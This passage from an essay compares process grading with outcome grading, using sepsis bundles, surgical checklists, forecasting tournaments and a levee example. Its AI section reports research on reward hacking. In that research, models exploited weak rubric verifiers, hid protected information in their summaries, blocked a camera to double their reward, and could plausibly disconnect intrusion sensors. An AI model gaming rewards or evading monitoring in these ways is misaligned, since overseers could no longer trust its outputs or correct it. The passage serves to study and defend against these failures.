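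Supporters also have reasons that don't depend on the whole bundle. Several medical societies and patient groups credit SEP-1 with making hospitals take sepsis more seriously. CMS cited studies of similar bundles built around antibiotics and fluids, and a 2019 review of such bundles found fewer deaths. But the benefit appeared regardless of how quickly patients got antibiotics or how much fluid they received, so the review gives little support to SEP-1's deadlines and volumes.

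Ford and colleagues judged that none of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias, and rated the overall evidence as low. They want CMS to reconsider basing hospital payments on SEP-1 scores, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America and five other organisations have recommended replacing the measure with one based on outcomes. The evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from SEP-1. But a hospital that loses money for failing the checklist may have given worse care or treated harder cases, and CMS can't tell which from the score.

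### Two results for surgical checklists

Surgical checklists are a useful contrast because they were designed to help a team during an operation and were used for grading only later. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checking that antibiotics were given on time.

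Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the list in eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Ontario later required its hospitals to publicly report their use of a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

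If deaths in Ontario had fallen in the same proportion as in the eight-city study, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. The Ontario data rule out a fall that large, but not a reduction in the odds of up to about 20%, which would still be worth having for a list that takes a few minutes.

One explanation is that the teams used the lists differently. Haynes and colleagues introduced theirs with training and local leaders, and checked whether teams did six basic safety tasks. The share of patients for whom teams did all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly all operations, but those reports can't show whether anyone paid attention. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklists probably failed because many teams hadn't really used them.

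That explanation is plausible, but if every failure is blamed on poor use, no result could count against a checklist. Someone would have to measure independently how well teams used it, before knowing the death rates. The eight-city study also had no comparison hospitals over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed to its result, and teams may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's death rate started at less than half the eight-city rate, which left less room for improvement.

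Ontario's hospitals all reported nearly 100% compliance, so a grader can't tell from the reports which teams used the checklist and which only ticked the boxes. A decade of green drill scores has the same defect.

### When compliance can stand in for results

Compliance is a fair substitute for results only if separate evidence shows that the required steps cause better results in cases like the one being graded. Hard cases can lower both compliance and survival, so a correlation between the two isn't enough. A randomised trial is much better evidence, and a before-and-after comparison with similar hospitals or counties that didn't adopt the rule is better than nothing. Expert agreement can't replace such tests, because doctors have followed widely accepted rules that later proved harmful.

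The decider must also have had a realistic chance to comply. Graders can compare cases of similar difficulty, or let the decider record at the time why a step didn't apply and have someone else review the reason. Without one of these adjustments, a hospital can improve its score by avoiding complicated patients.

The grader needs evidence that a step really happened, preferably a pharmacy time stamp rather than a ticked box, or an unannounced observer's report rather than the team's own. Steps should be weighted by the harm from missing them, so that a wrong entry on a form lowers the score less than a wrong recommendation to evacuate. The expected-loss calculation can supply those weights when there are reasonable estimates of the probabilities and losses.

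Closing a floodgate before the river rises meets all these conditions. We know why a closed gate keeps water out, a crew can close it as easily on an ordinary night as on a dangerous one, and an inspector can see whether it is closed. The evacuation order meets them less easily, because a clerk who checks it against the manual can't tell whether the manual's threshold is right. A county could reasonably grade the floodgate closing by compliance and the evacuation order by its expected loss.

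## Turning process grades into rewards for AI systems

A county can grade its officials with a slightly faulty checklist because most officials care about more than their score, but training adjusts an AI system based only on the reward. If a checklist gives credit for a useless sentence, training makes that sentence more common, and over thousands of practice answers the system is likely to come across most such faults.

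Trainers have three main ways to reward a model without waiting for results. They can score each step of its reasoning, score the finished answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or reward the actions an overseer approves in advance.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Step scoring began with arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with answer scoring on grade-school problems whose answers are whole numbers. People read the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake, either a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions to train a second model to score steps.

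The two kinds of feedback led to similar error rates. Without a scoring model, the rate was 23.5% with feedback on final answers and 22.3% when the model learned to imitate worked solutions.

The models differed in the reasoning behind their correct answers. A model trained on final answers alone made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer. For a model trained first on worked solutions and then on step scores, the figure was 3.8%. These figures are rough, because the raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting mistakes that either saw gives 22.8% and 7.1%. Still, we would expect this pattern, because a grader who checks only the answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

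Lightman and colleagues collected many more human step labels in 2023. They trained one checking model on those labels and another on final answers. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the step labels improved performance by about 8%, but collecting them took a lot of paid labour.

Later researchers looked for cheaper labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method, Math-Shepherd, that has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might score 0.75. Because these scores come from outcomes, the method requires repeated attempts, which a one-shot action doesn't allow.

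The same problem affects AI systems that act in the world. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that outside mathematics it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its correctness from the eventual outcome. *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that work on step scoring still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct.

A program can check some steps in a recommendation to evacuate, such as the calculation that 0.1 × 500 is 50. But no program can look up whether "the chance of failure is 10%" is correct, so a trainer would have to ask engineers whether it follows from the evidence. The engineers may disagree as often as the anaesthetists who reviewed malpractice claims. A model trained to imitate their judgments adds its own errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained directly on such a model's scores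 can learn to exploit the model's quirks without reasoning any better.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

With a rubric, a trainer can score an answer that has no answer key. A verifier, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The usual formula ignores the minus signs when it adds up the weights:

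reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

The reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a trainer writes five criteria for the levee decision, and the engineer puts the chance of failure at 10%. One answer gives that estimate and recommends evacuating. Another, much longer answer covers the river, the roads and the shelters, and recommends staying.

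| Criterion | Weight | Short answer: evacuate | Long answer: stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the latest river level and the time of the reading | 2 | No | Yes |
| Gives the engineer's estimate | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the open roads and the shelters | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends the choice with the lower expected cost | 3 | Yes | No |
| Contradicts the file | −1 | No | No |
| Reward | | (2 + 3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.6 | (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 |

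The long answer gets the higher reward, though following it has an expected cost of 50 units instead of 25. The verifier made no mistake, and every criterion is sensible. The recommendation has the largest weight, but an answer can make up for a bad one by meeting two criteria with smaller weights.

A gap of 0.1 can have a large effect on training. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group average from each attempt's reward, as in the levee simulation, and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If these were the only two attempts, the average would be 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the long answer would get +1 and the short one −1, the same as if their rewards were 1 and 0.

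Giving the recommendation a weight above 4 would fix this pair. But if the trainer then adds more items about shelters, maps and wording, a bad answer can earn points for those too, and the trainer has to raise the weight again.

### How models learn to exploit a rubric

The levee rubric fails because of what it rewards. A rubric can also fail because the verifier gives credit an answer hasn't earned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in another.

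A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. If the verifier newly credited 100 equally weighted criteria and all three models rejected 39 of them, the share would be 39%.

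| Subject and verifier | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the verifier had agreed with the panel on five criteria in six, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The same pattern appeared in medicine when the researchers trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers may therefore be less accurate on answers from a model trained to satisfy it.

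The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. On the levee, it might give full credit for a river level with no time.
- In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer never stated. "Engineers are monitoring the wall" might count as the engineer's estimate.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related point or the right general topic, so a paragraph about evacuations might pass as advice to evacuate.

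The strong verifier made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. The medical runs also differed on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

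A better verifier therefore helps a great deal with the first problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found that it doesn't solve the second. They asked the panel to compare the answers of the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

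On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The other runs showed a similar pattern. Even in the closest run, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric.

The likely cause is that the rubrics gave little weight to accuracy or to avoiding undesirable content. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, answers met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). They also became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations,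 and the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

### Why the missing criteria matter more for protective decisions

This second finding is more worrying for protective decisions. A trainer can find a verifier's errors by using a better verifier, but no verifier can detect failures on criteria missing from the rubric. If a county had the three best available models audit its AI adviser using the same rubric, the results would probably suggest that training had worked. The HealthBench score has the same weakness because it also comes from rubrics, and it kept rising for the model that judges without the rubric ranked lower.

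In the levee example, nearly all the harm depends on one line of the answer. A wrong recommendation can outweigh any number of correct paragraphs about roads, and extra paragraphs take up the official's time while the river rises. Rubric writers also find it easier to list what good advice contains than to list all the ways it could go wrong in a situation they have never seen.

The judges that preferred the original model were themselves AI models, which is a reason for caution. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that doctors would share its overall preferences. The panel may penalize long answers more than doctors would, though this wouldn't explain the rise in false claims.

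### Remedies that researchers tried in 2026

The simplest remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step but scored all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing when that criterion is missing. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for testing. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

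| Test and training method | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science), full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA (science), about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. It barely changed the best medical score, and the late average in the science run was still 12 points below that run's best. A trainer who used the full rubric and stopped at the right moment would have done better than one who used dropout and kept training. The training judge also still credited many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, though their share fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science.

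Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. With about 60% of them removed, the late medical average was 27.7%, slightly below the result with no dropout. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most produced an even lower average, 27.0%.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But they ran most settings only once. In the one setting they repeated, a medical task with a 4-billion-parameter model, two runs with ordinary dropout scored 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point gap is larger than any of the gains from dropping blocks, so those gains need to be replicated. The seven-point science gain is less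 likely to be due to chance.

Suppose dropout removes two of the levee rubric's five criteria each time. The long answer wins in five of the ten possible combinations and the short answer in the other five, so the equal pushes from GRPO cancel out. This is better than a steady push towards the wrong advice, but the model still doesn't learn to recommend evacuation. If the trainer always kept the recommendation criterion and dropped two of the other four, the short answer would win in five cases out of six. Yang and colleagues mention protecting some criteria in this way but didn't test it.

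A second remedy is to replace the AI judge with an ordinary program wherever a program can make the decision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An AI judge handles only the criteria that need interpretation. For the levee, a program could compare the river level in the answer with the gauge log.

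Yu and colleagues tested this on questions about images and found a useful but modest improvement. They wrote 1,000 defective answers and checked how often the scoring model gave them undeserved credit. When an answer reasoned about the problem but never gave a final choice, this happened 11.5% of the time with the program and 15.1% without it. For answers written to fool the scoring model, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%. Accuracy on normal answers was about 95% either way, so a trainer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to add the program.

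The same researchers also marked some criteria as essential, and an answer that fails one gets a reward of zero. If the recommendation were essential in the levee rubric, the long answer would fall from 0.7 to 0 and the short one would keep its 0.6. This stops extras from outweighing bad advice. But someone has to decide what the right recommendation is, and if they take it from the outdated manual with the 15% threshold, the short answer gets zero instead.

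The third remedy is to watch for when a model starts exploiting its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge so that they could tell when exploitation began. One bias was a bonus of 0.5 for answers that praised themselves. Models learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. One model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before any training. After training on medical prompts, it scored 47.4 without the bonus and 36.1 with the bonus, which had taught it to praise itself.

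The researchers then built an AI agent that searches the training logs for such changes but doesn't repair the reward. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a suspicious habit, and narrows down when the habit began. The agent detected all six cases, and its best version's estimate of the starting point was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained a real problem, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

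The agent detects suspicious changes in answers. It would have much less to detect if a model learned to apply the wrong evacuation threshold, because the answers would look careful and follow the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training that takes fewer resources. They show the model the rubric, let it write some answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel's score also came from the rubric, so a trainer can't use this likelihood to detect a missing criterion either.

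### Rewarding actions that an overseer approves

During a flood, an AI adviser might summarise the evidence, choose which gauges to check, and then make a recommendation. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with the rewards that follow it, so the adviser can learn to write a summary that makes its later recommendation easy to justify.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two training methods favour different actions:

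ordinary training: highest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: highest (reward now + overseer's approval now)

Although the training is short-sighted, the overseer judges whether each action is likely to help later on, and does so before anyone sees what happens. The system can therefore learn a long plan, provided each step makes sense to the overseer. Approval can come from a person, a rubric or another AI model. It can be slow during training, so a panel of engineers could spend a week on one simulated flood.

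Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments:

- In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high rewards for bad code. With MONA it earned lower rewards but did better on hidden tests.
- The second involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.
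- In the third, a simple program had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, and with MONA it didn't.

The hospital could have a problem much like the one in the camera experiment. If a system that controls the network loses reward whenever a sensor detects an intruder, it could get more reward by disconnecting the sensors first. Under MONA, the reward for disconnecting a sensor depends only on how the overseer judges that action at the time.

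Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, they had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from each summary, and rewarded the summary according to the result. The summaries again contained the applicant's nationality in hidden form. This is a second reason, besides luck, to keep results out of a process grade, because even an accurate outcome can reward a system for influencing events in ways its overseer doesn't understand.

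As Farquhar and colleagues stress, MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. If the overseer likes detailed lists of shelters, for example, MONA will reward the long levee answer just as a rubric would. Many one-shot protective actions consist of a single recommendation, and for these MONA leaves the main problem unsolved. It suits systems that handle a crisis over many steps, especially if they control their own sensors or write the reports that others use to judge them.

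Training a system on an overseer's approval may also make it less capable. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its most famous move looked like a blunder to experts until later in the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The rest of the game showed that the move was good, but if a system orders a puzzling evacuation, later events may never show whether it was right. For the AI systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA, which they offered as preparation for much more capable systems.

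### What carries over to protective decisions

None of these experiments trained a model to make one-shot protective decisions, but some of the results don't depend on the subject. In any rubric that adds up weights, enough minor items can outweigh a bad recommendation, and making the recommendation essential prevents this. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, and their proof applies to decisions about floods as well as loans. MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a system may have learned bad behaviour elsewhere in its training.

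Models will very probably exploit weak verifiers in this setting too, since they did so in medicine, science and instruction-following, with several different judges. The rates may differ, because the rubric studies that measured them trained models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. A larger model might give better advice from the start, or it might find the faults in a rubric sooner.

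The remedies are less certain to work. Nobody has shown that dropout leads to better evacuation advice, or that AI judges working without a rubric can pick the safer of two recommendations. Checking with a program worked on questions with known answers, but it's unclear how much it helps when engineers disagree about the odds. It's also unclear how much step scoring helps when a step depends on an uncertain estimate.

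In each of these studies, the researchers could detect reward hacking because they had a better measure to compare the reward with, such as hidden tests or a stronger judge. A trainer could do the same for protective decisions by simulating 1,000 floods with assumed odds and costs, training a model on the rubric, and measuring the expected loss from its advice. If the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the average expected loss also rises, training on the rubric is making the advice worse, and the trainer can find this out before any town relies on the model.

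## Checking whether the grades teach conformity

By simulating floods, a trainer can find out that a model's advice is getting worse while its reward rises, but not why. One possible cause is that the grade rewards the model, as grades can also reward people, for ignoring the evidence and choosing whatever the manual prescribes.

### What agreement with the manual costs

Suppose the county's flood manual prescribes the right choice on 70% of dangerous nights, and the official on the spot reads the situation correctly on 80% of them. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that a needless evacuation does as much harm as wrongly staying. (These numbers are invented too.)

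| | Manual right | Manual wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official's reading right | 56% | 24% |
| Official's reading wrong | 14% | 6% |

With only two choices, the official and the manual agree when both are right or both are wrong. An official who acts on their own reading is right on 80% of nights but agrees with the manual on only 62%. If the county rewards agreement, the official does best by following the manual every night, which earns a perfect grade but keeps accuracy at 70%. Better gauges wouldn't raise accuracy, because the official no longer acts on what they show.

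Even a small reward for agreement can have this effect. When the official and the manual disagree, the official is right 24 times out of 38, or 63%. If the official values a right decision at 10 points, departing from the manual is worth 6.3 points on average and following it is worth 3.7, so a penalty of more than 2.6 points for departing is enough to make the official follow the manual.

Conformity can improve accuracy. If the official read only 60% of nights correctly, rewarding agreement with the manual would raise accuracy to 70%. Even a good official shouldn't always depart from the manual. Suppose half of the official's readings are clear and 95% accurate, and the other half are murky and 65% accurate, for an average of 80%. An official who trusts the clear readings and follows the manual on murky nights is right 82.5% of the time, more often than one who always follows the manual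 or always trusts their own reading. The county wants officials to know when to depart, but a grade for agreement penalises every departure.

### Paying people to agree with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explained why workers might tell supervisors what the supervisors already think. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the Overcoming Bias blog, sets out the model in plain terms. It has four premises:

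1. A worker must make an effort to find something out, and the supervisor can't see how hard the worker tries.
2. The supervisor has a rough estimate of the answer, and nobody will ever learn anything better than the two estimates.
3. To encourage effort, the supervisor pays the worker for a report that comes close to the supervisor's own estimate.
4. The worker can find out something about that estimate.

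Suppose a chief engineer thinks a levee has a 4% chance of failing and pays a junior engineer for coming close to that figure. If the junior doesn't know the chief's estimate, a careful inspection is the best way to come close, because both estimates depend on the condition of the same levee. But if the junior has heard the chief mention 4% and then finds signs that suggest 10%, the junior earns more by reporting something near 4%, and the chief doesn't learn what the inspection found.

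The supervisor may do better to pay the same amount whatever the worker reports. According to Prat's later summary of the model, the worker then reports honestly but makes very little effort. Prendergast also found that the incentive to conform is likely to make firms centralise their decisions.

In reply, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) showed that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reporting. So the problem lies in how the supervisor pays for the report, and a better scheme may exist, but a simple mark for agreement does not solve the problem.

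According to the blog post, a boss in this model should hide their opinion for as long as possible, while real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation in the post is that these bosses' own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

Rewarding people for agreement encourages them to inspect the levee, but not if they already know the expected answer. Officials with a manual always know it, and a county can't hide the manual because officials need it to do their jobs.

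### Choosing what an able official would choose

People may conform even if nobody pays them to agree. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modelled an expert who wants to look competent. In terms of the levee, his premises are:

1. Some officials are better than others at reading danger, and neither the officials nor their supervisor know who is able.
2. Each official has a private reading of the situation, and acting on it leads to the right choice more often than ignoring it.
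3. The official cares only about the supervisor's opinion of their ability.
4. Able officials get one of the possible readings more often than other officials do.

In Prat's main example, half of the officials are able and the levee is dangerous on half of the nights. Able officials always recognise a dangerous levee, but when the levee is sound, their reading is a coin flip. The other officials' readings are always coin flips. An official whose reading is "danger" therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one whose reading is "safe".

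Suppose the supervisor expects officials to follow their readings and later learns both the order and the levee's true condition. The supervisor will then form the following opinion.

| Levee's condition | Chance that an official who evacuated is able | Chance that an official who stayed is able |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 67% | 0% |
| Sound | 50% | 50% |

Evacuating makes at least as good an impression in both cases, so an official whose reading is "safe" will evacuate too. When every official evacuates whatever their reading, the supervisor learns nothing about their ability, and the officials are right only half of the time.

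Now suppose the supervisor learns only whether the choice was right. The chance that the official is able rises to 60% after a right choice and falls to 33% after a wrong one. (Prat prints 40% instead of 33%, but the probabilities in his example give 33%.) Officials then want to be right, so they follow their readings and succeed 62.5% of the time, which is more often than when the supervisor sees more.

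This is consistent with Holmström's principle that an informative signal should always count, because that principle assumes the owner can write a contract in advance that sets how each signal affects pay. Prat's supervisor can't write such a contract and only forms an opinion of the official afterward.

The result depends heavily on the fourth premise. If able officials also recognised a sound levee at least 75% of the time, officials could follow their readings even when the supervisor saw their orders, and the supervisor would benefit from seeing them. Officials are driven to conform only when one reading is much stronger evidence of ability than the other.

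Many one-shot protective actions give officials a strong incentive to conform, because everyone sees the hospital go offline but often nobody learns whether the attack was real. Prat shows that this incentive weakens as people become more likely to learn the consequences, because only the fear of failure discourages conforming. If nobody ever checked the levee, an official would be choosing between looking 60% likely to be able and looking 33% likely.

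Letting a supervisor see the consequences can also make decisions worse. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, studied cases where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert who expects the supervisor to see the result may choose the action most likely to be right, even if its expected harm is greater. Staying at a 10% risk in the original levee example would be such a choice. In their model, when one state of the world is much more likely beforehand, the supervisor should see either the action or its consequences, but not both.

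A county can't hide an evacuation order from the public, but it can give the grader the gauge logs and messages the official saw. Officials in Prat's model can pretend to have had a different reading only because the reading is private, so sharing these records makes pretending much harder. This is a reason to grade the whole file instead of checking the order against the manual.

### A forecasting tournament

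In both models, people respond to a grade in a calculating way. An experiment run during a forecasting tournament tested how people actually respond. The tournament was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

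The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment 90 minutes of training in forecasting guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for accuracy, process, or both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful participants' written explanations were and how well they applied the guidelines.

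The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. They added up the penalties for all possible answers to a question, so scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

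The process group was less accurate than either of the other groups. It did about as well as the accuracy group on questions early in the season, then fell behind on later ones. This suggests that the accuracy group learned more from the results, although everyone saw them.

The two groups differed much less in individual accuracy than in the accuracy of their averaged forecasts. People in the process group had Brier scores about 0.018 worse than those in the accuracy group, and another measure of error showed no clear difference. The process group's forecasts may have been more alike, leaving fewer opposite errors to cancel out in the average. That would fit with conformity, but it's only a possibility because the individual and group figures come from different calculations.

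In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate, so the guidelines weren't obviously at fault. Simple gaming can't easily explain the result either, because the researchers didn't tell forecasters exactly which habits counted. Perhaps people who choose a guideline because it suits the question benefit more than people who use it because someone will check.

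Grading the process did help people share what they knew. For every 1,000 times they were read, explanations from the process group changed about 106 forecasts, and explanations from the accuracy group changed about 82. Across all the groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the explanation came from. The group accountable for both process and accuracy kept most of the advantage in both accuracy and persuasion.

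The researchers caution that they tested only one version of process accountability. They told people to use their own judgment about which guidelines to apply, and stricter rules or more detailed feedback might have produced a different result. The experiment also measured accuracy, not conformity. It gave people more than a hundred questions with clear answers to learn from, which no county official gets from real floods. It therefore supports scoring results over a long series of simulated floods more than after a single real one.

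### Sticking too closely and straying too far

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied conformity directly by asking people to make predictions from several clues that were only partly reliable. Holding people accountable for their process led them to stick too closely to the rules, while holding them accountable for results led them to stray too far.

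In the levee example, an official who always follows the manual gives up a correct reading on 24 nights in 100, while one who never follows it rejects correct guidance on 14. With a better manual or a less skilled official, wrongly departing from the manual would be the more common error. Patil and colleagues found that the benefits of process accountability depend on how effective the rules are and how much unavoidable uncertainty remains. In two further studies, they found that a group's norms could reduce either error.

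The type of task matters too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), describes experiments by de Langhe and colleagues (2011) in which answering for results made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks where they had to take in a whole pattern. Working out an expected cost is like the analytical tasks, while sensing that a set of gauge readings doesn't fit together may be closer to the pattern tasks.

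However, *What I do or how I do it* (2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about conformity. It combines two surveys, of 361 and 438 employees, with a laboratory experiment on 211 people. It concludes that holding people accountable for their process made them more willing to explore new ways of working, while holding them accountable for results made them less willing and more likely to rely on what already worked. Surveys can't establish cause and effect, since adventurous people may choose jobs where managers ask about methods, but the experiment makes that explanation less likely.

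The researchers reason that someone who is held accountable for results can defend a familiar method by pointing out that it worked before. Someone who has to explain the method itself needs a better argument, so they examine it more critically and consider alternatives.

### Grading the steps or the reasons

These findings conflict less when we consider whether people know what the grader wants. In most of the 2014 review's laboratory experiments, participants had to explain how they decided but didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred. People then tend to think harder and more even-handedly, because they need reasons that anyone might accept. But organisations usually publish the approved method, so employees can satisfy a grader by showing that they followed it. Patil and colleagues warn that this could lead people to conform to inadequate practices.

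The 2021 study makes the same exception. It predicted more exploration because the decisions it examined usually have no fixed procedure. Where there is an obvious, accepted procedure, it says, people held accountable for their process may just follow it. A flood manual is an accepted procedure, so the 2021 result gives a county little reason to expect compliance checks to encourage fresh thinking.

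"Process accountability" can mean grading people on how closely they followed named steps or on how good their reasons were. How well each works depends on whether the situation still resembles the one the manual was written for.

| | Stable situation | Changing situation |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for named steps | Prevents needless departures and is cheap to check | Keeps rewarding an outdated choice |
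| Grade for reasons | Costs more, and may excuse a clever but mistaken departure | Can reward someone who notices the change, if the grader recognises a good reason |

Suppose the manual used to be right on 95% of nights, and grading the official on agreement with it raised the official's accuracy from 80% to 95%. If new housing and a higher river reduce the manual's accuracy to 60%, the same grading lowers the official's accuracy to 60%, which is 20 points below what it was without grading, while the county still records perfect compliance.

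Grading reasons isn't a complete solution. Half of the tournament's process score came from people who read explanations, yet the forecasters graded on process still had the least accurate average forecast. The raters had all learned the same guidelines, and explanations that persuaded more readers didn't improve those readers' forecasts by more. A grader who works from the manual may also underrate an argument for departing from it.

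A county can reduce the risk of teaching conformity by requiring steps that inform officials' decisions without dictating them. For example, it can require officials to get the latest gauge reading, but it should avoid rules like "Evacuate only if the risk reaches 15%", which settle the decision in advance. The county can then check whether officials got the reading, and ask for their reasons when it grades the decision.

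How the county asks may also matter, since an official may respond differently to "help us understand your choice" than to "justify your choice". The 2014 review notes that the process groups in most experiments expected an interview about how they had decided, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups only got a bonus for good results. So part of the apparent benefit of process accountability could come from how the researchers treated people.

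### Testing with doctrine known to be wrong

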